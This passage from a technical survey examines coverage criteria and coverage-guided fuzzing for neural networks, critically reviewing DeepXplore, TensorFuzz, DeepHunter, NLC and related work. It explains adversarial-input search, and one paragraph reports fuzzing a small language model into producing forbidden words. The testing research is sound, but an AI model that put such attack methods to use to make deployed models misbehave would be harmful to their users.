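Measurements on real software also show that coverage is an imperfect predictor of how well tests find bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built thousands of test suites for five large Java programs and ran them on mutants, copies of a program with one small deliberate error each. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but largely because they contained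 more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, found that fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs, but the fuzzer with the highest coverage often did not find the most bugs.

Even in software, high coverage is only weak evidence that a test suite is good. Coverage is much more useful when it is low, because the report then lists code the tests never ran and so could not have found bugs in.

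### Thresholds, ranges and ranks

The first criterion for networks was neuron coverage, from Pei and colleagues. Write φ(x, n) for the output of neuron n on input x, T for the test suite and N for the set of neurons. With a threshold t,

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The idea is that each neuron responds to some feature of the input, so a test suite that never activates a neuron has never tested that feature. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Pei and colleagues took this as a sign that neuron coverage distinguishes thorough suites from superficial ones better than code coverage does.

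The score depends heavily on the threshold. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) measured the coverage of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone covered every neuron, so no further test could raise the score. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, with a threshold of zero, the single test (0.67, 0.37) gives full coverage because it turns both ReLUs on.

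Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data, from low(n) to high(n). They call this range the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. K-multisection coverage divides the range into k equal sections S(n, 1) to S(n, k) and requires a test in each:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ |{i : φ(x, n) ∈ S(n, i) for some x ∈ T}| / (k·|N|).

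This list is much harder to complete. One test covers at most one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least k tests. For LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, k = 10,000 gives 2.68 million requirements, and the MNIST test set met 37.2% of them.

Two other criteria count outputs beyond the range. Let U be the set of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and L the set that some test pushes below low(n). Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are

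NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2·|N|) and SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|.

The reasoning is that training has taught the network nothing about such outputs, so errors may be common there. Some of these requirements are impossible to meet. A ReLU that was off for even one training input has a lower limit of zero, and no input can push its output below that. If every neuron is like this, NBC cannot exceed 50%.

Ma and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by output. If topₖ(x, i) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer i, then top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that appear in such a set for at least one test:

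TKNC(T) = |⋃ₓ ⋃ᵢ topₖ(x, i)| / |N|.

A companion measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of leading neurons that the suite produces across all layers. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 1% of a test set is enough to reach the maximum top-k coverage of the whole set. Top-k coverage also can't rank individual tests, since every input has exactly k leading neurons in each layer.

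To check that the new criteria were useful, Ma and colleagues added adversarial inputs to the ordinary test images, and the scores generally rose. On LeNet-4, inputs from one gradient attack raised SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7% and top-1 coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%. But the attack images also doubled the size of the suite, and adding inputs can never lower these scores. Without a comparison suite that adds 10,000 ordinary digits instead, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the attack.

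### Borrowing from aviation software

The criteria so far treat each neuron separately. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, wanted one that tests how neurons affect each other, and they modelled it on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics guidance prescribes for the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome without help from the others. For their example, ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), four tests suffice:

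| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 4 and 1 only in the third. The decision also changes in each pair.

Sign-sign coverage treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive when its ReLU is on and negative when it is off. Each pair (a, b) consists of a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next. Two inputs cover the pair if switching from one input to the other changes the signs of a and b but of no other neuron in a's layer. The score is the fraction of all pairs that are covered. Three related criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large change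 in value.

The analogy with MC/DC is loose because a condition that stays true in the program contributes the same thing in both tests, whereas a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a later neuron takes input from three earlier ones, with weights 2, −7 and 1. On the first input, the earlier neurons have weighted sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, so the later neuron gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and is on. On the second input, the sums are −1, 2 and −1, so the later neuron gets −7 × 2 = −14 and is off. Only the first earlier neuron changed sign (a sum of exactly zero counts as on), so its pair with the later neuron counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second earlier neuron. If that neuron had stayed at zero, the later neuron would have received zero and kept its sign.

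Sign-sign coverage is still more demanding than neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues prove that a suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage, since any neuron that changes sign must be on for one of the two inputs. The most demanding criterion in their ordering is safety coverage, which requires a test in every feasible activation pattern. It is the counterpart of covering every path through a program and is unachievable for networks of realistic size.

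### Full coverage, and the error still missing

The two-neuron network is small enough for safety coverage. The first four inputs in this table cover all four of its activation patterns:

| Input | h1 | h2 | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| (0.67, 0.37) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.32 | A |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| (0.50, 0.52) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | A |
| (0.76, 0.46) | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.04 | B |

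The four-test suite reaches 100% neuron coverage with a zero threshold, 100% top-1 coverage and 100% safety coverage, and the network returns A for every test. It returns B for the fifth input, which lies 0.16 from the seed (0.6, 0.3), measured by the larger coordinate change, and has the same activation pattern as the second test. If A is the right answer for inputs that close to the seed, the suite has missed an adversarial input that could not have been detected from pattern-based coverage.

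Finer requirements would help only until harmless tests met them too. Suppose the training inputs fill the whole square, so that both neurons range from 0 to 1, and each range is divided into five sections. The fifth input, (0.76, 0.46), then meets a new requirement, because no earlier test has h2 between 0.2 and 0.4. But if the earlier tests also include the harmless input (0.9, 0.31), where h1 is 0.59, h2 is 0.21 and the class is A, that section of h2 is already covered. The fifth input's section of h1, the second, was already covered, so it meets no new requirement. Its class flips because h2 is large for that value of h1, and a criterion that checks one neuron at a time can't detect that combination.

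For ReLUs, a small part of the guarantee from code coverage still holds. If h2 is off in every test, the network never uses the weight of −2 on its output. Changing that weight to −200 would leave all the results the same, so the suite could not expose a fault in it. But the guarantee ends once a single test turns h2 on, and it applies only to the weights leading out of the neuron. The weights leading in affect the results by keeping the neuron off, perhaps wrongly. With a threshold above zero, even this partial guarantee fails. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a neuron with an output of 0.4 counts as uncovered although the next layer uses its output. As Yuan and colleagues put it, an unactivated neuron can still affect the prediction, unlike an unexecuted statement.

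*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a related dilemma. If the requirements are coarse, a few inputs meet them all and leave important behaviour untested. Finer requirements need a huge number of tests, many of which make the network do almost the same thing. Programs have this problem too, but a tester can look at an uncovered branch and work out which situation it handles, which isn't possible for photographs and an uncovered section of neuron 141.

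### Measuring distance from the training data

A different family of criteria starts from the training data. Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, first gives each input x a surprise value SA(x) that measures how far its neuron outputs are from those of the training inputs. One version estimates how rare the outputs would be among the training data, and another compares Euclidean distances. The tester then chooses an upper limit u and divides the interval from 0 to u into n buckets. As Feng and colleagues write it,

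SC(T) = |{i : u(i − 1)/n < SA(x) ≤ ui/n for some x ∈ T}| / n.

A good suite by this measure contains inputs at every level of surprise, from typical to very surprising. The score depends on u, and an input more surprising than u does not count toward it. Cluster coverage, from Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz, is simpler. It compares a new input's neuron outputs with those already stored and counts a new cluster if the distance to all of them exceeds a threshold.

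Neuron path coverage is meant to recover something like a program's control flow. Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. In each layer, they keep the neurons with the largest positive shares until these add up to more than a fraction α of the score. The neurons kept form the input's critical decision path.

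These paths determine the network's prediction. In VGG16, another standard classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, paths with α = 0.9 contained an average of 17.9% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the prediction for every training image, while setting all the others to zero changed it for 0.1% of the images. Because this evidence comes from switching neurons off, it is better evidence of relevance than there is for any of the threshold criteria.

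To turn paths into coverage, Xie and colleagues group the training paths of each class into k clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path. For a new input, they take the typical paths of the predicted class and compute a similarity in each layer: the number of neurons the two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m buckets. With c classes and L layers,

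SNPC(T) = (number of buckets covered) / (c·k·L·m).

A second version, ANPC, uses the distance between neuron outputs along the path instead of the overlap between paths. With ten classes, four clusters and 200 buckets, each layer adds 8,000 requirements. One might be to find an input whose similarity to the third typical path for dogs in layer six is between 0.700 and 0.705. Filling that particular bucket seems to be of little use to a tester, even if the path itself is meaningful.

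### Neural coverage and the case for it

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the problem was counting covered units at all, since neuron outputs are continuous and those within a layer are correlated. They drew up eight requirements for a good criterion. Four require it to describe neuron outputs as continuous values, capture correlations between neurons, and reflect both the shape and the density of the output distribution. The other four are practical, and include using training data, being quick to compute and having no settings for the user to tune. By their assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria met all eight.

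Their own proposal, neural coverage or NLC, measures how widely the outputs spread. For neurons i and j in the same layer, the covariance over the test suite is

cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ])(oⱼ − E[oⱼ])],

where o is a neuron's output and E is the average over all tests. When i and j are the same neuron this is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons m in it, and sums over the layers l:

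NLC(T) = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|.

For the hidden layer of the two-neuron network, the suite of four tests has an NLC of about 0.0061. Adding (0.76, 0.46) raises it to 0.0099, so NLC responds to the input that safety coverage missed. Adding (0.9, 0.05) raises it more, to 0.0247, even though that input is firmly in class A, because NLC increases with spread whether or not the spread leads to an error.

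Yuan and colleagues found that, in most comparisons on real networks, coverage under the older criteria depended more on the number of inputs than on their variety. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and made 10,000 near-copies by adding faint random noise. On ResNet-50, with ten sections per neuron, the near-copies added 40 percentage points to the k-multisection coverage of the training data, while the 10,000 genuine test images added 9. NLC ranked the sets the other way round, with 1.03 for the genuine images and 0.05 for the near-copies.

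In the next experiment, sets of adversarial inputs scored higher than the ordinary test set on both NLC and the boundary criteria. To find out what raised the scores, Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 test images with the same attacks while leaving their labels unchanged. They reasoned that this set should score above zero but below the full 10,000 test images, because it was smaller and contained no successful attacks. NLC produced that order in all six combinations of network and attack, while the boundary criteria did not produce it in any.

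Their fuzzing results are stronger evidence. The fuzzer altered images by blurring, rotating, restyling and so on, and kept those that increased the chosen score. ResNet-50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images kept under NLC, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 under random mutation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, NLC led to 9,975 errors and random mutation to 6,448. The NLC images also looked the most natural by two standard measures. The comparison with random mutation somewhat overstates NLC's advantage, because the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations for each image it kept, while the random one kept the first. But the other criteria also allowed up to 50 mutations and did worse. The best of them produced 5,983 errors in 9,380 images on CIFAR-10 and 7,902 in 10,000 on ImageNet.

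### What is wrong with NLC as a coverage score

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept the design of the fuzzing experiment and agree that NLC can be useful for guiding a test generator, but they dispute that it measures coverage. Jinhan Kim and Yoo, two of the five authors, devised surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC had outperformed, but most of the paper's objections are arithmetic that anyone can check.

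First, adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. Adding a test can't lower code coverage, because the lines that earlier tests executed still count as covered.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and updated the score only when it would increase, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and stays there when +5 and −5 are added. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

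Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These differences are too small to overturn the result about noisy copies, where the genuine images scored at least five times as high as the copies on every network. But they matter to a developer who wants to know whether adding fifty tests has improved a suite.

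NLC also has no maximum. A tester with 80% branch coverage knows that 20% of the outcomes remain and can list them. An NLC of 400 is meaningful only in comparison with another suite's score, so the tester can't tell from it when to stop or what is missing. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to raise the value as high as they can. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the eight requirements themselves. A criterion that uses continuous values and has no settings also has no units to count. The older criteria divide the outputs into sections, which is crude but makes their scores stable and bounded.

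Adding up the covariances also loses much of the information that NLC was meant to capture. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, all with a variance of 4. In the first layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other layer, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2, and the second is unrelated to either. The entries of each covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives both layers the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume that the outputs occupy and is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They concede that this would leave the other problems unsolved. It would also add a new one, since a single neuron that is off in every test makes the determinant zero for the whole layer.

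The last layer also dominates the sum over layers, supplying over 89% of the total in every network and dataset that Kim and colleagues examined. Its outputs vary over a wider range, and NLC doesn't correct for scale. The last layer may well be the most informative, as Kim and colleagues allow, but a tester could have measured it alone, without a criterion designed to describe every layer. They recommend reporting a separate score for each layer.

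Their last objection is that, in some experiments, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which test suite should score higher, and the order they chose is not always right. Noisy near-copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced an overall distribution of neuron outputs very close to that of the full CIFAR-10 test set, so by that measure they were hardly less diverse. Adversarial inputs also needn't have high coverage just because they reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that crashes a program usually covers far less code than a large suite that passes.

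Kim and colleagues also tested the assumption that perturbed images with unchanged labels make a weaker test suite than ordinary ones. They created 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier with DeepCrime, a tool that introduces the kinds of mistakes developers make when they build and train a network. The ordinary test images killed 44 mutants and the perturbed images killed 46. They suggest that the perturbations move images closer to the boundary between classes, where a slightly different network is more likely to give a different answer. A lead of two mutants is close to a tie, and Yuan and colleagues had ranked their perturbed set lower partly because it was only a tenth the size of the test set. The result shows that the assumed ranking can be wrong, but not how often.

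## Do fuzzers guided by neuron coverage find adversarial inputs?

A tester can also use coverage to guide a search. AFL keeps a mutated input if it takes a new branch, and several tools do the same for neural networks, using a neuron-based criterion in place of branches. These tools often find thousands of inputs that a network gets wrong. They may not need coverage to do this, because they also use gradients or large image changes, which produce errors without coverage feedback.

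### Making networks disagree

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in DeepXplore, a tool that compares two or more networks trained for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks assign to the same class. If a changed version of the seed makes them disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the disagreement serves as an oracle even when the tester doesn't know the right answer.

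DeepXplore picks one network j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input x to increase

Σₖ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x),

where the sum covers every network except j, Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. Increasing the sum keeps the other networks at class c, while the λ₁ term pushes network j away from it. The λ₂ term tries to activate the neuron. DeepXplore follows the gradient of this whole expression, much as a gradient attack would, and stops when one network disagrees with the rest. It is a fuzzer only in a loose sense, since its changes are not random. To keep images realistic, it may only do things like brighten or darken the whole picture or cover parts of it with rectangles.

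DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of 15 networks, starting from 2,000 seeds per network. The networks included image classifiers, malware detectors and steering networks for cars. Almost every seed led to a disagreement for the three ImageNet classifiers. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

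Pei and colleagues turned off the coverage term on MNIST by setting λ₂ to zero. Over three runs, the search found 2,394 disagreements without the term and 2,114 with it, a drop of about 12%. The term raised neuron coverage by only just over one percentage point. Increasing λ₂ from 0.5 to 3 also made the search take longer to find its first disagreement on all five datasets.

Pei and colleagues accepted fewer disagreements to get more diverse failures, because a tester can produce any number of failures by making tiny changes to one failing image. The coverage term raised their measure of diversity, the total pixel change between each new image and its seed, by 19% on average. But this measure doesn't show how much the failures differ from one another, and pushing every seed further in the same direction would also raise it. A larger distance is a disadvantage for a tester looking for adversarial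 inputs, which have to stay close to the seed.

### Keeping inputs with new activations

TensorFuzz, from Odena and Goodfellow, works more like AFL. It picks a seed, favoring recently added ones, and adds random noise to the pixels. It then runs the network on the mutant and applies cluster coverage to some of the neuron outputs, often just the class scores or the layer before them. If these outputs are far enough from all those stored, it keeps the mutant as a seed. Without this minimum distance, nearly every mutant would count as new, because the outputs are continuous and rarely repeat exactly.

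A separate rule determines whether the mutant has exposed an error, so a tester can look for failures other than wrong labels. Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors. They trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula for its training loss, which could produce NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. TensorFuzz found an input that did in each of ten runs, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples each found none. A gradient attack would be hard to apply because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

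The second experiment tested quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow trained another MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and neuron outputs to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, a large change if brightness runs from 0 to 1. For 70% of the images it tried, it found a altered version on which the two networks disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. These disagreements are not quite the same as adversarial inputs, since the original network may still give the seed's label while the 16-bit copy gives another, or the reverse.

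In a third experiment, TensorFuzz and random search each spent 24 hours looking for opening text that would make a small language model repeat words or produce any of ten forbidden words. Both got the model to repeat words. TensorFuzz got it to produce six of the forbidden words, and random search got it to produce one.

These are some of the best results for coverage guidance, but TensorFuzz and the random search it was compared with may have differed in more than coverage guidance. A fuzzer that keeps mutants can accumulate changes over many steps, even if it chooses which mutants to keep at random. Odena and Goodfellow don't say whether their random search could build on its own mutants. If it couldn't, some of TensorFuzz's advantage may have come from accumulating changes rather than from the activation test.

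### Label-preserving mutations

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) makes larger changes that people would recognise as harmless. Four of its eight kinds of mutation change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). DeepHunter moves the pixels at most once in any chain of mutations, because repeated moves can make an image unrecognisable. It can change pixel values repeatedly, as long as the result differs either in only a few pixels or by a limited amount everywhere. With limits of 2% of the pixels and 20% of the brightness range, for example, up to 15 pixels of an MNIST digit could change by any amount, or every pixel could change by less than 51 brightness levels. After a rotation, DeepHunter compares new mutants with the rotated image, so the rotation doesn't count towards these limits.

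DeepHunter counts a mutant as an error if the network classifies it differently from its seed, which assumes that the mutations preserve the correct label. It sets the errors aside and collects the remaining mutants in a batch, which it keeps for further mutation if the batch raises coverage. It usually selects batches that it has mutated less often, and within a batch it makes more attempts to mutate images with more of their pixel allowance left.

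Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours per criterion on seven networks, starting from images that the networks classified correctly. One of the criteria, bottom-k coverage, is the share of neurons that are among the k least active in their layer for at least one test.

| Criterion guiding the search | Average coverage before | Average coverage after | Errors found, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
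| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| K-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

Neuron coverage led to the fewest errors. There is little sign that a larger rise in coverage brings more errors, although a percentage point means something different for each criterion. K-multisection coverage rose by 47 points and led to fewer errors than bottom-k coverage, which rose by four. The contrast was sharper on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, where k-multisection coverage rose from 31.4% to 92.2% with 1,100 errors, while top-k coverage rose by 0.1 points with 6,800. The totals compare the criteria only with each other, so they can't show how many errors the same mutations would have produced without coverage feedback.

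On one network, ResNet-20, the search guided by neuron coverage found no errors. Xie and colleagues explain that after 24 batches, no mutant activated a new neuron, so DeepHunter stopped adding images to its queue. After that, every mutant was one step from an image already in the queue, and a single step of their conservative mutations rarely causes an error. Searches guided by the other five criteria each found at least 6,100 errors on the same network.

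The same thing can happen in the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. Suppose a fuzzer starts from the seed (0.6, 0.3) and can change each coordinate by up to 0.16. The seed turns on h1, and about one random mutant in four also turns on h2. Once the fuzzer finds such a mutant, neuron coverage with a zero threshold is complete, so no later mutant can count as new. But only about one in 384 inputs within this range belongs to class B. The fuzzer will usually reach full coverage long before it finds a label flip, and after that it mutates its existing seeds without guidance.

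### Was the coverage feedback responsible?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested early on that researchers had credited high coverage with finding errors that came from the adversarial part of the search. It argues that adversarial inputs lie throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search that deliberately looks for them will find them whether or not it raises coverage.

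Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by modifying two existing gradient attacks to promote coverage. One was PGD, which increases the network's error within a fixed perturbation budget, and the other was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that flips the label. They added a term to each attack that penalises layers in which a few neurons are very active and the rest are not. This pulls the neurons in a layer towards a similar level of activity, so more of them pass the coverage threshold. They varied the penalty's weight, which controls how strongly the attack promotes coverage, along with the perturbation budget and other settings, to generate 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. The suites spanned eight networks for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and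 steering.

They then checked how the suites' neuron coverage correlated with the attack's success rate (their measure of faults found), how natural the images looked according to two standard automatic scores, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. They measured this spread with Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology that is 1 if every class appears equally often and 0 if only one class appears. With ten classes, a suite with half its predictions in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine scores about 0.78.

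| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations | Results in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 | 21 | 64 |

In about half of the results, test suites with higher coverage found fewer faults. The predictions became less evenly spread across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others, so an attack designed to activate more neurons tends to push images towards those classes.

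Some of the loss of faults is expected, since an attack with two goals has to compromise between them. DeepXplore's own on/off test shows a similar loss. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that they measured correlations, not causes. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a search, but they don't claim it is useless. A fuzzer like DeepHunter uses coverage to filter random mutants, and coverage could in principle be useful for that even if it is a poor objective.

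Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner did test coverage as a filter in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). Their network, YOLOv3, draws boxes around people in pictures of crowds. They altered images and counted an altered image as a bug if the network's precision on it fell to 60% or less of its value on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. In some runs the altered image also had to raise one of three coverage measures. They added the bugs to the training data, retrained the network, and compared it with the original on adversarial images. If coverage selects more informative failures, networks retrained on bugs that met the coverage requirement should do better than those retrained without that requirement.

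Retraining on bugs found with the coverage condition did not improve precision more than retraining on bugs found without it. When the bugs came from natural changes such as brightness and blur, precision on adversarial images improved by an average of 60.3% with the condition and 63.5% without it. When the bugs were adversarial images, the averages were 63.5% and 67.2%. These differences are too small to suggest that coverage did harm. Only two networks in each group were retrained without the condition, and with natural changes those two differed far more from each other (58.3% and 68.6%) than the averages did. But the eight networks in each group retrained with coverage showed no sign of the expected benefit either. The experiment measured how much the bugs helped retraining, not how quickly each version of the search found them.

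The evidence that coverage helps comes mainly from the fuzzing experiment by Yuan, Pang and Wang, in which guidance by NLC or the best of the older criteria led to more errors than random mutation. But the guided fuzzer had more attempts per image, so coverage may have helped by selecting the more heavily altered images. If so, a fuzzer that kept the mutants with the largest pixel changes might do as well. Including such a fuzzer as a control would help to settle what coverage adds. Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge in their 2025 survey.

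### Coverage-guided fuzzing against gradient attacks

To be worth using, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage has to beat gradient attacks as well as random mutation, because a tester who can read neuron outputs usually has the weights too and could run a gradient attack instead. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on eight networks and three datasets. It used the methods of DeepXplore, DeepHunter and similar tools for coverage-guided fuzzing, and PGD and Carlini-Wagner for gradient attacks.

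Coverage-guided methods found adversarial inputs, but usually with larger changes that people could see. Yan and colleagues compare this to testing a program on inputs it was never meant to accept. They also found that effective adversarial inputs needn't raise coverage. Any fuzzer that uses coverage to choose its seeds may therefore discard a mutant that is close to changing the network's label and keep one that is much further away.

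*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison and added a larger network and higher-resolution images. Gradient attacks again beat DeepHunter (p < 0.001). If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The p-value does not measure how large the gap is.

However, PGD changes individual pixels by small amounts, whereas DeepHunter can also rotate or blur a whole image. A rotation by a few degrees may change many pixels by far more than a typical PGD budget allows, even though a person would barely notice it. PGD's higher success rate within its own budget therefore doesn't mean that it would have found the errors DeepHunter found.

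Developers often try to fix a network by adding failing inputs, with their correct labels, to its training data. This is called adversarial training when the inputs come from an attack. Yan and colleagues found that networks retrained on coverage-guided inputs better resisted the method that had produced them but remained vulnerable to PGD. Networks retrained on PGD inputs resisted PGD but not the coverage-guided methods.

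Yan and colleagues attribute this to the types of change involved, since some of DeepHunter's mutations are not differentiable and a gradient attack can't imitate them. The 2022 replication tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-guided search to differentiable changes. Adversarial training with gradient attacks still didn't fix the errors the search found, so differentiability can't be the whole explanation.

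None of this shows that coverage feedback is useful. A fuzzer that rotated and blurred images without measuring coverage would also produce failures that PGD misses. In the replication, inputs that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than inputs that didn't, which agrees with the result for person detection. Pei and colleagues reported that adding 100 DeepXplore inputs to the training data improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding random or adversarial ones, but the DeepXplore inputs differed from the others in several ways besides coverage, including the kinds of image change allowed.

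### Following the class scores

Coverage feedback is the same for a near miss as for any other miss, as with the equality check in `process`. A network's class scores change gradually, so they do indicate how close an input is to a label flip. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) presents a fuzzer that uses these scores and ignores coverage. The fuzzer needs no access to the weights or neuron outputs, so it also works on a network that a tester can reach only through an online service.

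DeepSearch takes a correctly classified seed and tries each pixel at the lowest and highest values that the perturbation budget allows. It then sets every pixel at once to whichever value gave the lower score for the correct class relative to its rival. If this relative score were a linear function of the pixels, the new image would have the lowest score possible within the budget. Real networks aren't linear, so DeepSearch repeats the process from the new image until the label changes or it runs out of queries.

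In the two-neuron network, repeating helps because the second round corrects a change to x1 that the first got wrong. The seed is again (0.6, 0.3), where s is 0.40, and each input can differ from its seed value by up to 0.16. Lowering x1 to 0.44 reduces s to 0.24, while raising it to 0.76 increases s to 0.44, so DeepSearch chooses 0.44. It chooses 0.46 for x2, which on its own reduces s to 0.12. Together these choices give (0.44, 0.46), where s is 0.10 and the class is still A. The second round starts from this point, where raising x1 to 0.76 reduces s to −0.04. Changing x2 would only increase s, so DeepSearch keeps it at 0.46 and reaches (0.76, 0.46), which is in class B. Neuron coverage gives no reason to prefer this input to any harmless one that turns on both ReLUs.

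An ImageNet picture with 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels has 150,528 values, far too many to test separately when each query takes time or money. DeepSearch therefore changes groups of nearby pixels together. After it finds an image that flips the label, it uses its remaining queries to look for one closer to the seed.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSearch with four other attacks that use only a network's scores. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with a limit on the number of queries. DeepSearch was the most effective at finding adversarial inputs, including on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, and its inputs were the closest to their seeds. Zhang and colleagues note that plain random fuzzing often finds no adversarial inputs within a small distance of the seed, even after a huge number of queries.

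## What did the first concolic testers for neural networks find?

Random fuzzing rarely finds an adversarial input close to a seed, so DeepSearch follows the class scores. A constraint solver can also find rare inputs. In 2018, Sun and colleagues built DeepConcolic, the first concolic tester for neural networks. It picks a neuron that no test has activated and solves for an input that activates it. They reasoned that an image has too many pixels for random testing to explore and a network has too many activation patterns for symbolic execution to cover, so a tester should run the network on actual inputs and solve only for selected patterns. Huang and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with that paper, add that a fuzzer can produce a lot of data but can't guarantee that any of it meets a particular test requirement.

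### From a requirement to a new input

DeepConcolic starts with a network, at least one input and a list of requirements in the form of logical formulas. Neuron coverage has one formula per neuron:

∃x: u(k,i) ≥ 0 on input x.

This asks for a test x on which neuron i in layer k has a weighted sum u of at least zero, so that its ReLU is on. A formula for sign-sign coverage asks for two tests, with the required sign changes between them. Because every criterion becomes a list of formulas in the same language, one loop can handle them all:

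1. Run the network on every test in the suite and cross off the requirements that the tests already meet.
2. Among the remaining requirements, find the one that some existing test comes closest to meeting.
3. Starting from that test, solve for a new input that meets the requirement.
4. Add the new input to the suite if it lies within a set distance of an input whose class is known. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up on the requirement once it has used too much computing time.
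5. When no requirements are left to try, pass the suite to the oracle.

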